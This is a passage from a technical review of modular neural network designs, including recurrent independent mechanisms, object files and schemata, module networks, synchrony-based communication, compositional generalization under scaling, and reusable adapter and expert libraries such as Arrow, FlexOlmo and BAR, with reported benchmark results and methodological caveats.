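Qₖ is the new query of module k, while K and V hold the keys and values of all the modules. The result is added to the module's own updated state, so a module that receives no information from the others still follows its own dynamics. Training adjusts all of these weights together to reduce the task error, and the objective has no term that rewards a module for matching a mechanism.

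### Tests under changed conditions

Most of the experiments changed something between training and testing. In the copying task, the network reads ten digits, waits through a stretch of blank inputs, and then must reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. RIMs made no errors at either length. An LSTM with the same number of hidden units, 600, was perfect at 50 blanks, but its cross-entropy error, where zero is perfect, rose to 3.56 at 200. At 200 blanks, a Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, scored 0.54, and the Relational Memory Core, a recurrent network with several interacting memory slots, scored 0.13.

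The variants in the paper's appendix complicate this result. When the researchers removed communication between modules, errors at 200 blanks ranged from about 0.6 to 5. When they removed attention to the input, networks with two to six modules had errors between 0.7 and 2.9. They take this to mean that every component matters. But a network with a single module, and so no competition or communication between modules, had an error of only 0.2. Most of the improvement over the LSTM on this task therefore did not require more than one module. The researchers note that the single-module network still differs from an LSTM because its module can attend to itself.

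Another test also used MNIST digits, fed to the networks one pixel at a time. The networks trained on 14 × 14 pixel images and then had to classify larger versions, whose sequences were longer and had longer empty stretches.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
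| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational Memory Core | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

At 19 × 19 pixels, RIMs with four active modules beat every other model by a wide margin, but with five they did worse than the plain LSTM. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the advantage looks fragile because it disappears when one more module is active. Goyal and colleagues describe the number of active modules as fairly flexible, which fits the results on the copying task but not these.

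The bouncing-ball test comes closer to the theory, because the physics stays the same while the number of objects changes. After training on videos of four balls, the networks were given 15 frames with six to eight balls and predicted the next 35. RIMs predicted the motion better than LSTMs did, both in this test and when trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely narrowed the gap. Early in training, the pattern of active modules followed the positions of the balls, but this link weakened as the predictions improved.

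RIMs and an LSTM learned to control a simulated running robot by imitating an expert, and earned similar rewards of about 5,300 and 5,400 respectively. When the researchers disturbed the robot's joints, the reward fell to 2,500 for the LSTM, 2,700 for RIMs with all six modules active, and 3,800 for RIMs with only three active. The two versions of RIMs differ only in how many modules work at once, so this is probably the paper's best evidence that selecting a few modules helps when conditions change.

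In another of the paper's tests, this time on ordinary text, networks that had learned English–German translation from parliamentary proceedings and news had to translate transcribed talks. RIMs scored 23.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 22.9 for a Transformer and 21.3 for an LSTM of about the same size as the RIMs. Adding French to the training data raised the RIMs' score to 24.2 and lowered the LSTM's to 20.4.

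Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard Atari game-playing program with RIMs and got higher average scores in 35 of the 41 games they list. The score rose from about 26,000 to 230,000 in *Demon Attack* but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in *Kangaroo*. These scores measure learning within one game. The researchers also ran what they call a very preliminary test of transfer, training on three games and moving the learned features to twelve others. Features learned with RIMs helped in nine of the twelve and hurt in three, while features learned with an LSTM helped in three.

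These experiments do not compare well-tuned systems on equal terms, and the paper does not claim that they do. The researchers usually matched the number of hidden units, which gives the LSTM more parameters. A layer of 600 fully connected units has 360,000 recurrent weights per gate, while six separate modules of 100 units have 60,000, plus some extra for attention. Model size therefore does not explain the RIMs' better results. Tuning is a more serious concern. On Atari, both versions ran with default settings. The paper reports no systematic tuning of RIMs, but it does report several module counts for RIMs and at most two sizes of LSTM. No independent team seems to have published a repeat of the main experiments, and the follow-up papers that ran RIMs again share several authors with the original.

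### Separating objects from rules

When every module has its own dynamics, a network that represents four identical balls in separate modules has to learn the same physics four times. The wine-glass example in the previous section illustrates the same problem.

*Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by splitting each RIM in two. In its network, SCOFF, an *object file* stores the current state of one object, and a *schema* is a set of parameters that describes how objects behave. In *Pac-Man*, each ghost would have its own object file for its position and speed, while all the ghosts would share two schemata, one for normal behavior and one for running away. At each step, the network applies every schema to each object file, compares the resulting states with a query, and keeps the update that matches best. SCOFF is closer to the causal view than RIMs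 are, since one module can serve every object that follows the same mechanism.

The change helped most in an adding task. The networks learned to add two or four marked numbers in sequences of 50, and then had to add as many as ten in sequences of 200. With ten numbers, the average error was 11.4 for an LSTM, 0.89 for RIMs and 0.05 for SCOFF. After training in mazes with rooms of 6 × 6 squares, SCOFF found its target in 82% of mazes with 10 × 10 rooms, against 56% for a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. A GRU with as many parameters as SCOFF reached 74%. Matching SCOFF's size therefore closed more than two thirds of the gap, leaving 8 percentage points.

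*Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) made the rules sparser. It was inspired by production systems, early artificial intelligence programs made of "if this, then do that" rules. The network selects an object to update, a rule to apply, and one other object to take into account. The chosen rule's own small network then computes the change. For objects at rest, the network can select a null rule, which does nothing. In most networks of this kind, every object influences every other at every step.

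On digits that moved up or down or rotated left or right, the network used a different rule for each of the four operations in all of the roughly 20,000 cases. However, its input included the name of the operation, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues' experts had to discover that there were different operations. The perfect separation is therefore a much weaker result than it looks. A later variant of RIMs, *RigLSTM* (2023), let each module also select which input features and hidden states to use.

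### Separate parameters, shared training signals

All of these designs give modules separate parameters. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) argues that separate parameters are not enough to keep modules independent while they learn. Its example is a taqueria in which one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If customers leave angry reviews because the meat made them ill, only the second cook should change anything. If the reviews also lead the first cook to stop heating tortillas, the kitchen will have to relearn that step.

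In a neural network, the equivalent of the reviews is the gradient, the signal that tells each parameter which way to move. Chang and colleagues write δ₁, …, δ_T for the signals to the different decisions, x for the record of what the system just did and f for the modules as they stood before the update. They require that

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

up to a constant. I is the algorithmic version of shared information, built from the Kolmogorov complexity of the previous section. Given x and f, knowing one signal should not help to describe another. They prove that modules remain independent throughout learning if and only if they start out independent and the training signals meet this condition.

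Nobody can compute I, but the training algorithm is itself a chain of causes and effects, and its programmers know the whole graph. They can therefore check it for a hidden quantity that feeds into several signals at once. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, always have such a quantity, because the probabilities must add up to one and raising any of them lowers the rest. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also have one, because the same sum feeds into several signals. Methods that learn the value of each action from the next step alone have none, provided that each action has its own parameters and the sequence of states contains no loops.

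The experiments used tiny tasks with two or three decisions, and the new task differed from the old one in only one decision. The method that met the condition was a kind of auction. Each action has a small network that bids for that action to be chosen. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the winning bid of the next round. The main comparison was with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Both learned the original task about equally fast, but when only the last of three decisions had to change, the auction adapted 13.9 times more efficiently. It also adapted faster in the eight other transfer tasks.

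Chang and colleagues added the right control, a version of PPO with a separate network for each action but coupled training signals. It adapted more slowly than the auction in all nine tasks. In a further experiment, the programs learned one task, then another, then the first again. The auction relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but so did the version of PPO with separate networks. Separate parameters therefore explained the whole benefit in that experiment. Even with this control, the comparison has a weakness, because the auction also differs from PPO in learning the values of actions rather than their probabilities.

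The argument still exposes a gap in the earlier designs. Parascandolo and colleagues met part of the condition by training only the winning expert, but all their experts learn from one discriminator. A RIM network would probably fail the condition, because a single error signal reaches the modules, including those inactive at that step, through a shared output stage and the attention that links them. Goyal and colleagues found signs of this when they switched off individual modules after training. The modules had come to depend on one another if too many were active at once.

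### Modules that a question puts together

The networks described so far have to discover which module should do what. An older design, the neural module network, lets the structure of a sentence decide. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built it to answer questions about images. A standard grammar parser analyzes the question, and simple rules turn the analysis into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout is

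measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

One module finds the red regions of the image and another finds the circles. A third shifts the attention from the circles to the area above them, a fourth keeps the overlap with the red regions, and the last checks whether anything is left. The modules learn these functions rather than having them programmed. The one labeled "attend[red]", for example, learns to find red things because it appears in every question about them.

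The design suits recombination because the network can answer a new question by rearranging existing modules. On artificial images of colored shapes, it answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 65.3% for a monolithic network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When Andreas and colleagues removed all questions that needed six modules from the training data, the network still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly. The modules did less well on ordinary photographs, where they scored 42.7% alone, below the 48.8% of a simple LSTM. Combined with the LSTM, they scored 54.8%, about one point above the best earlier system.

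This modular architecture involves no causal claim, because "above" and "red" are parts of a question, not processes that produce the image. Its results support using modules for recombination but don't test the causal principle. They also depend heavily on the parser, and *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) shows that the parser fails on more complicated questions. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", no piece of the layout mentioned a cylinder. Later versions learned the layout as well. The model in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) chose among a few candidate layouts that still came from a parser, and the one in *Learning to Reason* (2017) generated a new layout for each question.

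### Synchrony as a way to communicate

After 2021, the idea of sending each input to a few modules spread mainly through mixture-of-experts language models, whose designers do not claim that the modules represent causal mechanisms. Mittal and colleagues found that trained modules often fail to match the rules that generated their data. Researchers have continued to study small modular networks, focusing more on how modules exchange information.

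Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, borrowed an idea from neuroscience. According to a disputed hypothesis, groups of brain cells communicate well when their rhythms are in step and badly when they are not. In their network, SyncNet, every module has a content state and also a *phase*, an arrow of length one that works rather like the hand of a clock. Module k receives the messages mⱼ of the other modules, weighted by how closely their arrows zⱼ line up with its own:

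received message = (1/M) × Σ mⱼ ⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩, summed over all j ≠ k

M is the number of modules that receive the image. The product ⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩ is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At each step, the arrows turn under learned forces that align some pairs of modules and push others apart. One more module doesn't receive the image and must produce the answer from what the other modules send it.

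In the main test, SQOOP, networks must judge whether one of 36 objects stands in a given spatial relation to another. The test is harder when each object appears with fewer partners in the training questions. All the networks were nearly perfect on pairs they had seen in training. In the hardest version, with one partner per object, SyncNet answered 72.9% of questions about new pairs correctly, 5.1 points more than the next best network (guessing gives 50%). With eight or more partners, the better networks were about equal. On a second test, which required reasoning about several objects but no new combinations, SyncNet scored 91.9%, behind a Transformer at 93.7% and the best network at 95.5%.

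Willems and colleagues then tested whether synchrony was responsible for the benefit. Freezing the phases of a trained network reduced its accuracy on SQOOP to chance, so the network clearly used them. But a new version trained to have modules select messages by content, as in ordinary attention, scored 72.5%. Synchrony is therefore one of several workable methods. They attribute the benefit to the division into modules, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Replacing the modules' separate recurrent networks with one shared network lowered the score to 67.0%, but results varied by several points between runs, and the shared version also had fewer parameters.

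The comparison was more careful than those of 2019. The researchers ran every network five times. On SQOOP, SyncNet had 0.83 million parameters, and its closest rivals had 0.71 and 1.01 million. The researchers used mostly the same training settings for every network and tuned two of the baselines that had failed to train. They did not include RIMs. They also left out neural module networks, because earlier work on SQOOP had found that these generalize well only when people specify both the layout and the form of the modules by hand. They have not yet tested whether modules trained on one task help with another.

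## The case for one general network trained on varied data

SyncNet's advantage disappeared once each object had appeared with enough different partners in training. Supporters of one general network would expect this, because they think a standard network learns the structure its tasks share if the tasks are varied enough. Most of their evidence concerns recombination, so it is relevant to whether transfer needs a modular architecture but hardly relevant to whether causal knowledge helps.

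### Scale, simplicity and wrong divisions

The case rests partly on the work of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that scale with computation had consistently beaten methods with hand-coded domain knowledge. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts this conclusion with the view of Goyal and Bengio, who worked on RIMs, that reliable generalization to new conditions needs built-in assumptions that scale does not supply.

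A division made by hand can also be wrong. If a language model has one module for physics and another for history, each module must learn arithmetic separately, because both subjects need it. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), modular networks can save a great deal of training data if their division matches the true structure of the task, but designers seldom know that structure. Even on artificial tasks, *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) used a special learning rule to match the modules to the parts of the task before ordinary training began. By contrast, a monolithic network can divide its capacity in whatever way lowers the error.

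Learning the components and the rule for combining them is simpler than memorizing every combination, because the network has to store less. If training tends to find the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well, a large network should learn to recombine components without any modules.

Some evidence favors building structure into the network. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which designs with built-in physical symmetries kept their advantage as the models grew. Designers in that field know the structure exactly, since rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* reports that image networks built to keep attributes such as color and shape separate beat the best monolithic network by 21% on average, though they needed many more parameters.

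### Tasks made from components

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested the argument on the simplest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They define a compositional task family as M components and a rule that combines up to K of them into a task. Different selections must give different tasks. The rule must also be compact, meaning that the length of the shortest program for it grows more slowly than exponentially with K. This excludes families in which every combination is a special case and knowing the components would not help. Redhardt and colleagues call the components "modules", but these modules are parts of the tasks, and the learner need not have matching parts.

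In their main family, a small network with random weights, the *hyperteacher*, generates the tasks. Each component is a table of weights Θ. A task gives each of its components a strength z, chosen from 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0. The hyperteacher adds up the tables in these proportions and applies the result to an input x, a list of 16 numbers:

y = Ω × ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …) x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table, shared by all tasks, that produces the 16 outputs. The learner has to predict y from x and a description of the task. Because of the ReLU, the output for a combination is generally not the sum of the outputs for its components, so the learner can't solve each component separately and add the answers.

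A count for M = 16 and K = 3 shows why memorizing becomes expensive. The number of ways to choose three components is

(16 × 15 × 14) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 560

With six possible strengths for each component, this gives 560 × 6³ = 120,960 tasks. Each task has a combined table of 16 × 16 = 256 weights, so storing every table separately would take about 31 million numbers. The 16 component tables contain only 4,096 numbers in total. Doubling M to 32 doubles that total to 8,192, but the number of ways to choose three components rises almost ninefold, to 4,960. If each task used six of the 32 components, there would be 906,192 ways to choose them.

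A smarter memorizer could store the three relevant tables for each of the 560 choices and mix them as needed, which would take 430,080 numbers. The standard learner in these experiments had four hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 3.2 million weights. That is enough for this solution, so limited capacity can't explain why the learner would recombine components at this size.

### More tasks and larger networks

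Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks and tested the trained network on them. They scored it with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that its predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. Its score improved as they added components, combined more of them in each task, or held out a smaller share of the tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

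The share held out is a little misleading on its own. With three components per task, 32 components give 4,960 possible combinations, so holding out 90% leaves 496 for training. With 16 components there are only 560 combinations, so holding out 12.5% leaves 490. A network trained on the first split therefore sees about as many combinations as one trained on the second, although each component appears in only about half as many of them.

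With enough data, wider and deeper networks did better on held-out tasks, even though they had more capacity to memorize the training tasks. This is the paper's best evidence that training favors the simpler solution.

The format of the task description had only a modest effect on performance. Redhardt and colleagues tried six versions, including the list of strengths, a verbal instruction, a scrambled code and a set of worked examples. With 16 components and three per task, R² was 1.00 for three versions and between 0.95 and 0.98 for the others. In a second task family, the network had to choose grid-world actions that suited a combination of preferences. It chose correctly 92% of the time with the simpler descriptions and 82–84% with the scrambled ones.

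These results seem to conflict with an earlier study that shares two authors with Redhardt and colleagues' study, *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023). In the earlier study, modular networks generalized to new combinations but monolithic ones did not. However, the monolithic networks were two standard designs for adapting to a task from examples, and they didn't receive a task description as an extra input. Redhardt and colleagues showed that recombination is possible without modules, but they did not repeat the comparison with a modular network, which might have needed fewer tasks. They accept that architecture affects data efficiency, since a transformer needed fewer training tasks than their plain network. They also drew fresh inputs throughout training, so their study provides little evidence about learners with only a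 few examples of each task.

### A compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network does not need to grow exponentially to handle every combination. For any number of components M and any error tolerance ε above zero, some ordinary ReLU network reproduces the hyperteacher to within ε using on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons. The theorem assumes bounded weights and inputs, and strengths that add up to at most 1. The proof builds the network in three stages:

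1. The first layer mixes the component tables in the right proportions. This takes only weighted sums, which a layer computes anyway.
2. The next layers multiply each mixed weight by its input. A ReLU network cannot multiply exactly, so the proof uses the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximates the curve of the square with short straight lines.
3. The last layers add up the products and apply the ReLU and the table Ω.

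Between 0 and 1, n straight pieces of equal width approximate x² with an error of at most 1/(4n²), so ten pieces give an error of at most 0.0025. The number of pieces needed depends on the precision required, not on M, so the two terms in the theorem add rather than multiply.

The theorem answers the objection that a monolithic network would have to store every combination. But it only shows that good weights exist, and doesn't show whether gradient descent, the usual training method, will find them or how many training tasks that would take. Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open question whether gradient descent will find them, and point to earlier evidence that trained networks tend toward simple solutions. The theorem also doesn't give monolithic networks an advantage over modular ones, because a modular network that stores one table per component also grows linearly with M.

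### Which combinations the training data must cover

Scale does not help if the training tasks leave out the wrong combinations of components. Schug and colleagues state two conditions on the training tasks. *Compositional support* means that every component appears in at least one training task. *Connected support* means that no group of components appears only in tasks that exclude all the others. This holds if any two kinds of training task are linked by a chain in which each kind shares a component with the next.

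Schug and colleagues give an example with six components, in which the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every component appears, but no task combines one of the first three with one of the last three. A learner can fit all the training tasks perfectly and still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 fixes this. Schug and colleagues prove that if a modular learner of the right size perfectly fits three random tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in all, it will almost surely handle every combination of the six components.

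In an invented example, a network's output is the sum of two hidden units after the ReLU. Component A sends 3x to the first unit and −2x to the second, while component B sends −2x to the first and 3x to the second. A learner never trained on A and B together may swap B's two weights and still get every training task right. For x = 1, B alone gives 3 with or without the swap. When A and B are combined, the correct output is ReLU(3 − 2) + ReLU(−2 + 3) = 2, but the learner computes ReLU(3 + 3) + ReLU(−2 − 2) = 6.

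Modules don't solve this problem, since the learner in Schug and colleagues' example was modular. Redhardt and colleagues extend the point to every kind of learner. If the support is disconnected, two different hyperteachers can produce identical training data, so no learner can tell from the data which one is right.

In their experiments, where each task combined three of 16 components, performance on new combinations suffered when one component never appeared in training or when the components fell into two separate groups. Making a few components especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare noticeably reduced performance. The researchers suggest that a network can easily memorize the few tasks that use a rare component, so training does little to make it learn the component itself. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that image models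 also depend more on the variety of data than on the amount, in line with *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*.

### Reading the components from a trained network

If a network recombines components, its internal activity should show which ones the current task uses. Redhardt and colleagues tested this by training a linear decoder to predict each component's strength as a weighted sum of the activity in a hidden layer. On held-out tasks, with 16 components and three per task, the decoder's R² was between 0.90 and 0.99. When the network received only worked examples of a task, a decoder applied to its hidden layer reached an R² of 0.90, while one applied directly to the examples scored −0.23, which is worse than always guessing the average. The network had therefore inferred the components from the examples.

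Networks that generalized better were also easier to decode. Some networks received the exact strengths as input and still failed on new combinations, and that information had faded by their deeper layers. Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in four image generators, which drew a requested combination correctly more often when a decoder could identify its parts. Decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the kind of prompt. This is a correlation, and prompts that are easy to draw may also be easy to decode.

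### How far this applies to language models

Researchers can't list the components of ordinary text, so they can't check whether a language model's training data has connected support. Instead, they ask questions that combine facts the model already knows. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured how often models failed a two-step question when they could answer each step correctly. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. Writing out intermediate steps helped more. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed on 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not.

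Newer models have become much better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. The Gemini scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning directly, and some may have gone undetected. Even so, the improvement is too large to fit the idea that general networks have hit a fixed limit.

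The scale needed for recombination is far beyond that of most academic experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, were right only about 50% of the time on a simple two-step task about birth years, where guessing would give 33%. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), recombination improved steadily with model size on artificial tasks. But *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that neither scale nor low training error guarantees recombination, which depended on a suitable combination of depth and connectivity.

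Coverage matters for language models too. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the training text also included two-step facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best mix of text formats, the model later answered 76% of two-step questions about such people, including people who did not appear in the final round of training on questions. For people described only through single facts, it answered 82% of one-step questions but only 1% of two-step ones. The rule for finding a friend's birthday is the same for everyone, so the model seems to have learned associations about particular people instead of the rule. Without the extra text, models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-step questions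 about people described only through single facts. These models are tiny by current standards, and the result doesn't show that much larger ones would fail in the same way.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar failure to the network's layout. A small transformer could combine two facts only if the second had already served as a second step during training. Its lower layers found the answer to the first step, but for facts that had not been used as a second step, its upper layers had only learned to turn a finished answer into output. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves share parameters and ran the network as a loop, it could use the same stored fact at either step. This counts against the claim that data alone is enough, although the remedy reused the whole network rather than dividing it into modules.

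Experiments with later training show the value of varied combinations more directly. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for correct answers about data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations, such as inserting an item, hardly helped with chains of operations, while training on chains improved both. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

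Researchers disagree about whether rewards alone can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model learned to build chains of three to five parts only if it had first studied two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it had the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier study in which rewards did teach models to combine skills they already had. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model that had missed one operation during reward-based training could not fill the gap by practicing that operation alone. It had to practice combinations that included the operation.

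## The case for modules as interchangeable parts without causal claims

Retraining a whole model to add one missing skill is expensive, and it may be impossible if the data belong to someone else. Some engineers therefore want interchangeable modules, so that one team can improve its own module and swap it in without changing the rest of the model. Modules for "news" and "code" can serve this purpose without matching any mechanism in the world. This view is easier to test than the causal one, because the test is whether a module still works after the swap.

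### From mixtures of experts to adapters

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton gave the idea its standard form in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). When one network learns several different tasks, changing its weights to help one task can hurt another. The four researchers instead trained several networks, called experts, alongside a router that weights their answers (the soft routing described earlier). Every expert runs on every input, so doubling the number of experts doubles the computation. Many of today's large language models avoid this by running only the experts with the highest weights. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer in these models has its own router and its own experts, which are small feed-forward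 networks that process each token separately.

According to Ruder and colleagues' survey of modular designs, a module can attach to an existing network in three ways. It can change the network's weights, which requires no extra computation at run time because engineers can add the changes beforehand. It can add learned vectors to the input, which takes very few parameters but tends to perform worse. Or it can process a layer's output before the next layer receives it, which tends to perform best but slows the model down.

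Learned routing can make training unstable, or it can collapse so that some modules are never used. A system can combine modules by averaging their weights or outputs, or by passing data through them in sequence, as the Guaraní parser does.

The most widely used add-on module is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds a small correction:

h = Wx + s × ABᵀx

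Here s is a scaling number, and A and B are tall, narrow tables with r columns each, where r is the rank. In a model whose internal states are lists of 4,096 numbers, a square table W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 4, A and B each have 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 weights, for a total of 32,768, or 1/512 as many as W. An adapter of this rank is limited in what it can do because it reduces every input to four numbers before computing the correction.

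Adapters are small enough to share easily. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, count more than 22,000 of them for Meta's LLaMA models alone as of 2025.

### A library of adapters

A collection of adapters is useful for new tasks only if something can pick the right ones. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, built a library from 256 language tasks as follows:

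1. Train a separate adapter on each task for a short time.
2. Write out each adapter's weights as one long list and measure how similar the lists are.
3. Sort the tasks into ten groups with similar adapters.
4. Train one new adapter on the pooled data of each group.

The second step relies on the observation that the more similar two tasks' adapters were, the more the tasks gained from training together.

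An unseen task has no examples for learning the routing, so the researchers' method, Arrow, derives it from the adapters themselves. Arrow finds the direction in which each adapter changes its input most. At every layer, it compares the current token's internal state with these directions, selects the adapters whose directions match best, and mixes them in proportion to the match. It needs neither further training nor the adapters' training data.

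On ten unseen tasks, Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) had a mean score of 63.8% without adapters and 65.6% after ordinary training of all its weights on the 256 tasks. With 256 separate adapters, it scored 64.8% when the adapters were averaged and 66.6% with Arrow. With the ten group adapters, it scored 67.1% when they were averaged and 67.4% with Arrow. On the larger Mistral 7B, Arrow raised the score with the 256 adapters but slightly lowered it with the ten.

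In a control experiment that sorted tasks into ten groups at random, the averaged adapters still scored 66.4%, so most of the gain over the plain model did not depend on finding tasks that belong together.

The library helped more when a new task came with some training data. With a tenth of the usual data, an adapter trained from scratch scored 53.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, while one that started from the library scored 68.2. With all the data, the gap shrank to 3.3 points (75.5 against 78.8). This is what one would expect if the modules carry over something useful, because prior knowledge should matter most when examples are scarce.

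These adapters came from one laboratory, which trained them in the same way on a curated collection. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tried the same thing with 958 user-uploaded adapters for one Llama model. Across 62 target tasks, the plain model averaged 46.7%, and a new adapter trained on each task's 100 examples averaged 65.7%. Arrow scored 47.1% with 30 randomly chosen public adapters. The researchers' own method, which used the 100 examples to choose and weight public adapters, scored 65.2%, or 67.5% if it could also include the new adapter.

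In that last result, the extra adapters seem to have helped mainly by keeping the new one from fitting its few examples too closely, so the small gain may not show successful reuse. When Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with random numbers and kept the new one, the score was 67.2%.

Reuse did work with closely related adapters. The gains were consistently larger when the pool consisted of adapters that the researchers had trained on the other target tasks. Removing the 20 best-matching adapters for each task reduced the gains to the level of random numbers. Public adapters may also differ in ways unrelated to their subject, such as training settings, and few are documented well enough to check. So an adapter can be interchangeable in the sense that it is compatible with a model, yet still not help that model.

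### Joining experts that different owners trained

Adapters make small corrections. Joining large experts that have never trained together is harder, because each one may come to represent its inputs in its own way. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a model for this purpose, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe in *FlexOlmo*. It lets organizations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data:

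1. Everyone starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward networks to make a second expert and trains only the copy on private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. The owner also trains one row of numbers that the router will use to recognize inputs for that expert. The row starts as an average summary of the owner's documents.
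4. To join the experts, engineers place them side by side and stack their rows into one router.

The frozen public expert gives all the owners a common reference point. Without this step, the average score of a version with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. The router also needs a correction because each private expert is trained against only the public one, so several may outscore it on the same input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public expert scores 1.0 on a history question and the math and code experts score 1.3 and 1.2. Subtracting 0.5 from every private expert's score sends the question back to the public expert. The actual correction improved performance by about one point.

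With some further tuning of the router on public text, the four-expert model reached 47.8. A mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data from the four sources scored 51.5 with twice the computation, and 46.3 with equal computation and half the data. Keeping the data apart therefore lowers accuracy somewhat when computation is plentiful. A version with eight experts averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, where the public model scored 42.4, but this version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them on each token.

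Separate ownership also lets an owner withdraw a module. Removing the news expert lowered the scores for writing news and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. However, the separation does not guarantee that training data stays secret. Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7% of a sample of the math expert's training documents from a joined model that included that expert, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen them.

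The same recipe fails at later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that an expert for tool use scored 20.3 when all the shared layers stayed frozen and 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could change. Tool use involves new special tokens, which a frozen layer can't learn. Their system, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage and averages the different versions of those layers at the end. It adds four new experts to the original model, for math, code, tool use and safety.

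| Approach | Overall | Math | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| Fully separate models, joined by a router | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| Fully separate models, weights averaged | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Retraining, later stages only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Retraining, with extra domain text first | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 |

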